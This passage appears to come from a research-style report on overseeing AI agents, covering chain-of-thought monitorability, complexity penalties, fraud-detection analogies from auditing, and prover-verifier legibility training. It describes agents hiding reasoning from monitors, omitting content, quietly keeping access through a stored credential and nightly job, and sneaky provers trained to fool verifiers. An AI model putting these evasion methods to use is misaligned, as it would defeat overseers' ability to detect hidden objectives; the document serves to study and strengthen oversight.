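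Difficulty had a larger effect than the limit. The same model averaged 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones, and models were also less monitorable on the harder tasks in the evaluations. Since hard tasks tend to need long reasoning, an overseer who compared long and short chains of thought across different tasks could easily mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of length. A fairer comparison would vary the length of reasoning while keeping the model and task the same.

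There is also evidence that compressing reasoning can make it harder to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and in one of them the cause was training that compressed the chain of thought. Further training restored some of the lost monitorability, but a developer who never compressed the reasoning wouldn't need to restore it. OpenAI also lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability, because they encourage a model to write down less of its thinking.

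### Newer models can leave more unwritten

The advantage of reading a model's reasoning depends on the model needing to write it down, and newer models have less need to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. It finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one of the tests that the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

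Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. But in March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented their limited control as good news, because a model that can't keep a topic out of its reasoning can't easily hide it from a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models in that study had less control over longer chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning greatly reduced their control.

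By November the evidence was less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. It also found that models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

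Length still offers some protection against models hiding things in their reasoning. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models omit content unprompted. If long reasoning is harder to censor, a penalty that shortens it would remove one of the remaining obstacles to hiding something.

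### Penalizing actions without penalizing reasoning

Developers often count everything a model writes in tokens, so a penalty on total tokens is easy to apply. But the penalty per token is the same for a command that stores a credential as for a sentence that explains why. An agent can then take extra actions without increasing its total penalty by explaining less.

Suppose the four plain steps of the date-parser repair take 200 tokens of commands and edits and 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The overseer uses this as the reference and subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens above it. All three versions below pass the tests:

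| Version | Action tokens | Reasoning tokens | Score, penalty on all tokens | Score, penalty on action tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, full reasoning | 200 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain steps and nightly job, full reasoning | 400 | 1,700 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Plain steps and nightly job, little reasoning | 400 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the penalty covers all tokens, the agent that adds the nightly job and barely explains it gets a perfect score. The agent that explains the job in full loses 0.04, although a monitor would need its reasoning to tell a helpful test schedule from an attempt to keep access. If the penalty covers only action tokens, the agent gains nothing by leaving out the explanation.

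Penalizing actions is therefore safer than penalizing reasoning, even before considering how a limit on reasoning affects accuracy. The main reason is the harm that shorter reasoning could do, since StepShield provides only weak evidence that fewer actions make an agent easier to monitor. An action penalty also needs a better unit than tokens or steps, because storing a credential takes fewer of both than writing thorough tests. If the overseer instead counts new permissions and programs that keep running after the task ends, the agent can rerun its tests and write out its reasoning without a penalty, but it would be penalized for adding the nightly job.

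## How well does complexity work as a warning sign of fraud?

An overseer deciding whether a new permission is justified has to ask what it is for. Auditors ask the same about business deals and have long treated needless complexity as a possible sign of fraud. Researchers have also measured how well a similar signal identifies fraudulent work.

### What auditors do with an overly complex deal

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the rules for audits of public companies. Under its standard *AS 2401*, auditors look for significant transactions that fall outside a company's normal business or are unusual in their timing, size or nature. They have to find out the business purpose of each one. They read the documents, compare them with management's explanation and check whether the deal went through the company's usual approval process.

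The auditor then considers whether the purpose, or the lack of one, suggests fraud. The PCAOB lists nine factors to evaluate, and one is whether the transaction's form is "overly complex", for example because it involves several companies in the same group. Others include whether the transaction lacks economic substance, whether it helps the company reach a financial target, and whether management cares more about how it appears in the accounts than about what it does. So an auditor selects a transaction because it is unusual, and then considers complexity as only one of several factors.

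The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) uses almost the same words in *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under this standard, a company's structure may be a risk factor if it is unnecessarily complex compared with others in the same industry, so similar companies serve as the auditor's reference plan.

Neither board treats complexity as proof of fraud. The PCAOB notes that warning signs can have innocent causes, such as a misfiled document or an accounting mistake. It also lists signs that an auditor looking only for complicated deals would miss. For example, fraudulent bookkeeping entries may contain round numbers or have little or no explanation.

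### How Enron's extra companies hid losses

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is the best-known example of complexity hiding what a deal was for. It used many special purpose entities, which are companies with one narrow job. These also have ordinary uses. For example, a bank financing a power plant may want the plant to belong to a separate company, so that the parent company's other debts can't affect it.

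Some of Enron's entities, known as the Raptors, were supposed to protect it from losses on its investments. Normally a company gets this protection by paying an outsider to take the risk. But the Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares and rights to them. A simplified version with invented numbers works like this:

1. Enron owns shares in a technology company worth $100 million.
2. It provides an entity with Enron shares worth $50 million.
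3. The entity promises to make up any fall in the value of the technology shares.
4. The technology shares fall to $60 million, so the entity owes Enron $40 million.
5. Enron records the $40 million as a gain, which cancels its loss.

No outsider has taken on the loss, because the entity can pay only with shares that came from Enron. If Enron's share price falls too, the entity can't pay. In 2001 the investments and Enron's shares both fell, and the arrangement collapsed.

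Each step resembles normal finance, and a reader has to follow all five to see that the money goes in a circle. Counting the steps wouldn't reveal this, since a genuine hedge can have just as many. Asking what would change without the entity is more useful. Enron would own the same investment and suffer the same loss, but would have to report the loss. The entity affected only the accounts, and the PCAOB's questions about financial targets and accounting treatment are meant to uncover this.

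### Why the UK narrowed its test

Banks, lawyers and estate agents in the UK have to check their customers for money laundering. Regulation 33 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017) required them to examine the background and purpose of any "complex or unusually large" transaction as far as reasonably possible, and to monitor the customer more closely to decide whether anything was suspicious. Like the audit standards, the rule called for an inquiry and did not presume guilt.

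The rule was a problem for businesses that handle almost nothing but complex transactions. HM Treasury's *Improving the effectiveness of the Money Laundering Regulations* (2025) gives mergers, corporate property sales and tax transactions as examples. Of those who answered the Treasury's consultation, 41% thought the rule made firms too cautious, and 54% supported limiting it to unusually complex transactions. The Treasury concluded that most firms already read it that way, but that some were applying it too widely. The percentages measure respondents' opinions, so they don't show how often the rule raised false alarms.

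Since 30 June 2026, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* have required firms to make the extra checks if a transaction is "unusually complex" or unusually large given its nature. Using six companies may be routine in a merger but is not in the sale of a small flat.

This is close to the difference between complexity and excess complexity in an agent's plan, but "unusual" and "unnecessary" mean different things. Coding agents often write tests that their task doesn't require. A check for unnecessary work would flag those tests, but a check for unusual work wouldn't, because so many agents write them. An overseer could therefore avoid many false alarms by comparing a plan with other agents' plans for similar tasks. But misbehavior that was common enough would look normal, which is also a problem with learning a single agent's habits.

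### Do fraudsters write more obscurely?

Few studies measure how well complexity identifies fraud, but good data exists on a related signal, obscure writing. For *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, Markowitz and Hancock (2016) collected 253 papers, mostly biomedical, retracted for fraudulent data. They matched each with an unretracted paper from the same journal, usually from the same year and on a similar subject. They also collected 62 papers retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations.

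Their obscurity index adds up three features (jargon, abstract wording and words about causes) and subtracts two (readability and positive words such as "improve"). They first put all five on a common scale so that none dominates the total.

| Group | Papers | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted for fraud | 253 | 1.17 |
| Not retracted | 253 | −0.46 |
| Retracted for other reasons | 62 | −0.86 |

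The difference between fraudulent and unretracted papers was highly significant and appeared in all five features. Fraudulent papers also cited about 3.5 more references on average, which Markowitz and Hancock interpret as a way to make the papers more work to check. But the fraudulent papers were not significantly longer, so comparing word counts would not have revealed the effect.

The index was a poor detector of fraud, and the researchers call it unfit for that use. It classified 57.2% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. It flagged 60.5% of the fraudulent papers but also 46% of the unretracted ones.

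A real difference between two groups can be a poor way to tell them apart if it is small compared with the variation within each group. Here the average obscurity scores of fraudulent and genuine papers differ by a little under half a standard deviation, based on the study's standard errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random fraudulent paper is more obscure than a random genuine one only about 62% of the time.

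Some of the difference may come from language background rather than fraud. The first author worked in Asia for 79 of the fraudulent papers and 42 of the unretracted ones, so more of the fraudulent papers may have come from people writing in a second language. The effect did not vary significantly between continents, but the imbalance could still have contributed to it.

Later results are mixed. A student thesis, *Psychology of Scientific Fraud*, found no significant difference in obscure writing among 88 matched papers, although a sample that small could easily miss an effect of this size. *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, by Bless, Waldis and colleagues, reports much better results from models trained on the text of retracted papers. The best reached F1 scores above 0.9 at detecting the output of paper mills, organizations that produce counterfeit articles. These models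 relied on typical phrases and repeated words, not on difficult writing. An overseer who knows what a particular kind of misbehavior looks like may likewise do better by searching for it directly than by measuring complexity.

Research on company reports is broadly consistent with the study of scientific fraud. Markowitz and Hancock cite a 2011 study by Humpherys and colleagues, which found more complex words and longer sentences in fraudulent reports than in honest ones. They also describe a 2008 study by Li, who found that companies with poor earnings wrote longer annual reports with more complicated sentences. Poor earnings are not fraud, though, and a company with bad results may have more to explain.

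### When would an honest designer choose complexity?

*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) uses an economic model to show that when buyers can judge quality only imperfectly, even a seller with nothing to hide may make a product hard to understand.

In the model, a designer offers a product to a buyer, who can accept or reject it. The designer secretly decides whether the product is good or bad, and whether to make it simple or complex. Complexity doesn't change the product's value, but it makes the buyer's information about quality less reliable. The designer wants the buyer to accept whether the product is good or bad, but earns more from a bad one.

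Suppose the buyer accepts any product that seems more likely to be good than bad. In this hypothetical example, inspection gives the right answer 80% of the time for a simple product and 60% of the time for a complex one.

| Buyer's belief before inspecting | Actual quality | Chance of acceptance if simple | Chance of acceptance if complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be good | Good | 80% | 100% |
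| 70% likely to be good | Bad | 20% | 100% |
| 30% likely to be good | Good | 80% | 0% |
| 30% likely to be good | Bad | 20% | 0% |

A buyer who starts out 70% confident that the product is good accepts every complex product. Inspections of complex products are so unreliable that, by Bayes' rule, even a bad result leaves a 61% chance that the product is good. Both designers therefore prefer complexity, including the one with a good product, who avoids the 20% risk that the buyer misjudges a simple version. A buyer who starts out at 30% rejects every complex product, so both designers simplify, and the one with a bad product hopes the buyer will mistake it for a good one. In this example, complexity depends on the buyer's initial belief and is not evidence of quality.

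In the full model, designers also adjust the quality of what they offer, and the buyer's initial belief has to match the quality that designers actually supply. Asriyan and colleagues find that complexity then goes with poor quality in some circumstances and good quality in others:

| Change | Quality | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer needs the product more | Falls | Rises |
| Designers compete more | Rises | Falls |
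| The designer's interests move closer to the buyer's | Rises | Rises |

If we apply this to agents, a hurried overseer who approves nearly everything is like a buyer who badly needs the product, and can expect plans to get worse and more complicated. Comparing plans from rival agents should make them better and simpler. Asking one agent for several plans might not help, since they could all serve the same objective. If developers make their agents more trustworthy, overseers may check less, which gives even a well-meaning agent less reason to keep its plans simple.

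In the model, if buyers could judge simple products perfectly, designers would offer only good products and keep them simple. Simplicity is therefore most useful when the overseer can reliably check the simple plan.

The model assumes that designers choose complexity to influence the buyer. It doesn't cover more ordinary causes, such as habits from training or trouble clicking the right button, which probably account for much of the excess in agents' work.

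### How many flagged plans would be guilty?

Even a much better signal than obscure writing produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 serves a hidden objective, and that a complexity flag catches 80% of those plans and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged plan serves a hidden objective is

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.8%

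Out of 100,000 plans, 100 serve a hidden objective. The flag catches 80 of them, but it also flags 9,990 honest plans. At ten minutes per flagged plan, review would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 21 hours for each dishonest plan caught. Penalizing every flagged plan would mean penalizing about 125 honest plans for each dishonest one.

The overseer can improve these odds by narrowing the flag, as the UK did with its rule, or by adding a second check. The table's rates are invented except in the last row, which shows a flag only as accurate as Markowitz and Hancock's index.

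| What triggers a review | Guilty plans found, of 100 | Honest plans flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flagged plans that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity flag | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Narrower flag that catches 40% and wrongly flags 1% | 40 | 999 | 3.8% |
| Complexity flag plus an independent check, equally accurate | 64 | 999 | 6.0% |
| Complexity flag plus an independent check that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 64 | 100 | 39% |
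| Complexity flag plus a check that mostly repeats it | 64 | 4,995 | 1.3% |
| A flag as weak as the obscurity index | 60 | 46,200 | 0.1% |

Adding an independent check with a low rate of false alarms makes the biggest difference, raising the share of flagged plans that are fraudulent from under 1% to 39%. But because a plan is now flagged only if it triggers both checks, the number of fraudulent plans missed rises from 20 to 36.

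Two checks are independent if an honest plan that triggers the first is no more likely than any other honest plan to trigger the second. Counting a plan's words would be a poor second check after counting its steps, because the same honest plans would tend to trigger both. In the table, a check like this wrongly flags half of the honest plans that the first check flagged, so it hardly helps.

Auditors have the same problem with people. The PCAOB warns that several employees may give an auditor the same misleading explanation, which makes a false story look well supported. Auditors therefore check with outsiders. The IAASB describes an audit in which the auditor wrote to a bank, learned that a subsidiary's account did not exist, and then found that the company had overstated its cash. In the date parser case, asking the agent why it stored a credential is like asking management. Asking the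 team whether anyone wanted nightly tests, or checking the repository's record of how the token was used, is more like writing to the bank.

The flag's accuracy also depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 8% of plans involved cheating, about the rate that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon, about 41% of the plans flagged by the original complexity flag would involve cheating. But many cheats take fewer steps than honest work, so a complexity flag would probably catch far fewer than 80% of cheating plans.

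### What auditors can't do to a company

The comparison with auditing works well as long as the overseer only reviews plans. Overseers and auditors both depend on explanations from the party they are checking, and both must judge whether an odd arrangement has a legitimate purpose. In some ways the overseer's job is easier. According to the PCAOB, fraud generally requires an incentive, an opportunity and a way to rationalize it. An overseer can see an agent's opportunities in its list of permissions and remove some of them. Unlike an auditor, who can't rerun a company's year, an overseer can also run the same agent on the same task again.

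An AI agent's incentives are harder to see than a manager's. Auditors know that managers may want a bonus or a higher share price, and can look for deals that would help them get either, but nobody has a comparable list of what an AI agent might want.

The comparison fails most seriously in training, because auditors don't train the people they audit. Companies do learn to avoid red flags, which is one reason auditors use surprise visits and stock counts. But when a developer builds a complexity penalty into the reward, training changes the agent itself by strengthening whatever behavior avoids the penalty. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the penalty or plan to evade it.

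Suppose training with a penalty continues until honest and guilty plans both trigger the flag 2% of the time. Out of 100,000 plans, the flag now picks out 2 guilty ones and 1,998 honest ones. The guilty share of flagged plans is 0.1%, the same as if the reviewer had picked plans at random. The number of flags has fallen by four-fifths, but 100 plans still have a hidden objective. Flags would also become rarer if the penalty had removed the hidden objectives, so the overseer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the penalty had worked.

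## Can agents be trained to produce work that is easier to check?

A complexity penalty only indirectly encourages work that overseers can check, and an agent can learn to avoid the penalty without making its work clearer. Legibility training rewards checkability directly. A weaker model reads the agent's work and scores how likely it is to be correct, and the agent earns the most reward for correct work that this checker scores highly. The training does not penalize extra length that helps the checker.

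An agent trained to produce work that is easier to check may learn to persuade instead of explain, like the model whose dense programs misled human reviewers. Researchers have tried to prevent this by also training a model to write convincing wrong answers, so that the checker learns to reject them.

### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the idea as a game between a powerful but untrustworthy prover and a weak but trustworthy verifier. Both see the same yes-or-no question. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says "yes". They cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

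In one example, a verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier accepts if there is a plus sign at that spot. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the spot that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

The prover's best strategy depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, it does best by telling the verifier nothing useful, because the verifier would use any real information to say "no" when "no" is right. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, the prover does best by supplying good evidence whenever such evidence exists. Anil and colleagues proved that at the equilibrium of this second version, a prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes" and no prover can convince it of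 a false one. This is a reason for overseers to decide what evidence a plan must include before any agent starts writing one.

### Training a helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models that write out solutions to grade-school math problems. They wanted a prover and a verifier that meet two conditions:

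- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers settled for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks.

One large model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. Training goes through several rounds, each with the same steps:

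1. Collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. Train a new small verifier to give the correct solutions higher scores than the incorrect ones.
3. Train a new prover by reinforcement learning, telling it at random to be helpful or sneaky on each problem.
4. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the collection.

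Each round's verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. The prover and the verifier also train on separate problems.

To calculate the reward, the researchers compare a solution's score from the verifier with the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Here are the rewards for four solutions with invented scores:

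| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is rewarded only for solutions that are both correct and convincing to the verifier, so training discourages methods that the verifier can't follow, even when they work.

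### Clearer solutions but fewer right answers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model for correct answers alone. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgments. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, but they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

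The researchers' method, checkability training, avoided this. By the last round, the helpful prover solved considerably more problems than the starting model, and contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. But checkability training improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, and this shortfall is the legibility tax.

The clearer solutions weren't necessarily short. In an example that OpenAI published, the problem gives a girl's age and asks for the age of another girl's father. The starting model solved it in two sentences, each containing one multiplication. After five rounds of checkability training, the model used nine sentences, because it repeated the relevant fact from the problem before each calculation. A penalty on length would have discouraged this repetition, although it saves a hurried reader from having to look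 back at the problem. (One example can't show how length changed overall.)

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. In a small pilot study, ten people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. But the participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers suspect learning or fatigue affected the results.

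If the pilot's results hold, the same training that makes a model's honest work clearer also makes the model better at deceiving people when told to. This may be acceptable for a math model in a laboratory, but it is more worrying for an agent with access to a company's code, because the developer would be training it in the behavior that overseers fear. The developer could train a separate model for the sneaky role and never deploy it, though that would also change the training.

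### How strong should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers of several sizes, measured by the computing power used to train them:

| Verifier's size compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to understand |
| Between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 | Training worked |
| Equal | The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to understand |

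A very small verifier may be unable to check a solution however clearly the prover writes it. With the smallest one, the prover repeatedly promised to introduce "useful notations" in its answer to the age problem, then gave the father's age in dollars. If the verifier is as large as the prover, the two are so similar that the prover can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers suspect that these problems limit which verifier sizes work, but they did not tune the training separately for each size, so better settings might have widened the range.

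Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the initial round, no attack broke a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but some attacks broke verifiers a thousandth of its size until round 4.

A developer can't keep using the same verifier indefinitely, because the agent may outgrow it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a similar problem with rewards for coding agents. Its experiments covered tests, written scoring guides, user feedback and automated checking agents, and it concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent becomes more capable.

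### What happens when only persuasion counts?

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, the verifier's score alone. The prover had no assigned role and was not directly rewarded for correct answers. This is close to ordinary training on human ratings (RLHF).

In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. By then it had learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier scored highly, and they used these answers to train the next verifier. Over several rounds, the prover generally needed more training to find a new way to fool the verifier, so the verifiers became more robust. But the solutions did not become significantly easier for people to judge. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has shown this version helps people.

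Another version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score if its answer matched its role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and a fixed penalty otherwise. This version fits the theory better than the reward in the table above, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then score well by recognizing the sneaky style, without learning to find mistakes.

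The same thing could easily happen with agents. If every sneaky plan in training hid a credential in a script, a verifier might learn to penalize scripts and still approve a plan that hides a credential somewhere else.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Some of the legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to work out an answer and to justify it. Working out the answer may require trying approaches that fail, but a reader checking it needs only the argument that worked. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn the first model's reasoning into a clear justification.

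Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. It has three parts:

1. A solver, which the researchers train only for correctness and then leave unchanged.
2. A translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions. In its faithful role it has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role it sees the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.
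3. A small verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as in the earlier game.

This changes what completeness means. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover's answers to be correct, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct answers. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to repeat the wrong answer, and a good verifier should reject it.

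They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school math problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator and one with 1.5 billion as the verifier:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, for which Kim and Lee put the gap at 60% versus 80%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game may have done worse because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. The 35-point difference in the table therefore probably overstates the benefit of decoupling. Decoupling also takes more computing power, because the system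 has to generate every solution twice.

Whether the translations are easier to check is less clear, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured during training, and they published one example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the two roles produced nearly the same solution:

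| | Faithful translation | Sneaky translation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 42 books yesterday | 42 books yesterday |
| Step 2 | 3 × 42 = 126 books today | 3 × 42 = 126 books today |
| Answer | 168 (correct) | 126 (wrong) |

After training, the faithful translation leaves out the last step, 42 + 126 = 168. A reader who only checks whether the answer matches the final line would accept the wrong solution and question the right one. The faithful translation from before training was much longer and included the addition. Kim and Lee describe the shorter version as getting straight to the point, but it is harder to verify, at least for a reader who doesn't redo the problem.

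A translator helps overseers because the developer doesn't have to train the agent's chain of thought to please a checker. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, a monitor can still read the original reasoning.

But a translation of an agent's plan would need a stricter test of faithfulness than whether it leads to the same final answer. "Correct the parser and set up regular testing" fairly summarizes the date-parser agent's nine steps and leads to the same result, but it omits the stored credential. A developer would have to compare the translation with every action the agent took and penalize omissions.

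### Shorter reasoning can be less useful to a weaker model

The library example is only one problem, but a much larger study also found that short reasoning is often not the most legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on math, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two much weaker models longer and longer beginnings of each piece, asked them to finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy over all the lengths. They call this average transfer utility.

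Transfer utility is calculated similarly to TRACE, the method for detecting copied answers, but the scores mean nearly opposite things. Early success in TRACE suggests that a model didn't need its own reasoning, whereas early success in transfer utility suggests that the reasoning helps someone else. It could also mean that the reasoning gave away the answer near the beginning, but the rankings stayed similar when the researchers removed everything from the first appearance of the answer onward.

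These are the results for five of the models, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short reasoning | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B, and weaker models got more help from it. Length was only part of the explanation, since adjusting for it changed the ranking just moderately. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful to weaker ones, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and its reasoning ranked first in usefulness.

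Transfer utility also helped predict how well weak monitors could verify math and logic, though it was less informative for questions that depend on facts. Roytburg and colleagues measured it only on problems that all the large models had solved. This limitation matters for overseers in particular because reasoning that helps a weak model reach a right answer might help it reach a wrong one just as efficiently. The sneaky prover is designed to test that possibility.

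### The most revealing route is not always the shortest

Legibility has a slightly different meaning in robotics. A robot's motion is legible if a person watching can quickly tell what the robot is trying to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictable motion, which is what a person would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. The paper's experiments supported the idea that the two can conflict.

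When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together, the most predictable motion is a straight line. But for most of that motion, a person watching can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for. If the arm first swings out to the right, the person can tell much sooner, even though the path is longer.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested exaggerated robot movements on people who were new to the robot. Exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to a limit, beyond which people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

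Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, applied the idea to plans with many steps, such as delivering packages or stacking blocks. For each task, they generated up to 200 plans that reach the true goal. They then used a program as the observer, which guessed after every step which of four goals the plan was for, assuming that efficient plans are more likely. The chosen plan is the one with the highest value of

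average legibility over the plan's steps − γ · number of steps

where γ (gamma) is the penalty for each step. This is a complexity penalty, so the experiment shows how such a penalty affects plans meant to reveal their goal. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest plan when the observer sees every action:

| Type of task | Penalty per step (γ) | Legibility, compared with the shortest plan | Length, compared with the shortest plan |
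|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 0 | 3.08 times | 3.21 times |
| Delivering packages | 0.01 | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Delivering packages | 0.1 | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| Stacking blocks | 0 | 2.44 times | 6.24 times |
| Stacking blocks | 0.01 | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Stacking blocks | 0.1 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, the plans became far too long. Some repeated the same actions in loops because each repetition raised the program's confidence about the goal. A large penalty removed the loops but also nearly all of the gain in legibility. A small penalty was a sensible compromise for deliveries, making plans 17% longer and 43% more legible, but it worked less well for blocks.

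Plans that the program scores as clear may not be clear to people. Persiani and Hellström did not test their plans on people, and a person watching a robot move the same block back and forth might well think it was broken. The best penalty also differs between tasks, so a developer can't reuse a value of γ from these results for coding agents.

The same conflict can arise in an ordinary coding task. Suppose the date-parser agent follows the four plain steps and then adds a fifth, in which it lists every file, permission and scheduled job it has changed. The list makes the work easier to review, but the penalty of 0.05 per extra step lowers the agent's score from 1.00 to 0.95. An overseer who wants such lists would have to include them in the reference plan.

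A robot can exaggerate its motion to help the person watching infer its goal, but an agent with a hidden objective could use the same method to suggest the wrong goal, for example by publishing a careful list of changes that omits the credential. So a plan that looks legible is reassuring only if the overseer can check it against what the agent did, or has good reason to think a dishonest agent couldn't have produced it.

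### From math solutions to code

Prover-verifier training has also been useful for checking programs. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) took correct solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, had to decide whether each program was correct.

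This verifier could ask questions before deciding, unlike the one in Kirchner and colleagues' game. In theory, asking questions lets a weak verifier check many more kinds of problem than it could by reading a single message. One version had two provers that couldn't communicate, so the verifier could compare their answers.

After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained to work alone. But the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs, and a change to the training method improved its accuracy considerably. Part of the 11% gain may come from comparing them with a weak baseline. The experiment also didn't measure whether people could follow the exchanges.

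Having one model question another can help even if neither is trained for it. In a test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for a wrong answer to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving the verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that the guarantees from the theory of interactive proofs don't apply to such models, because the prover may defend wrong answers persuasively and the verifier may miss valid objections.

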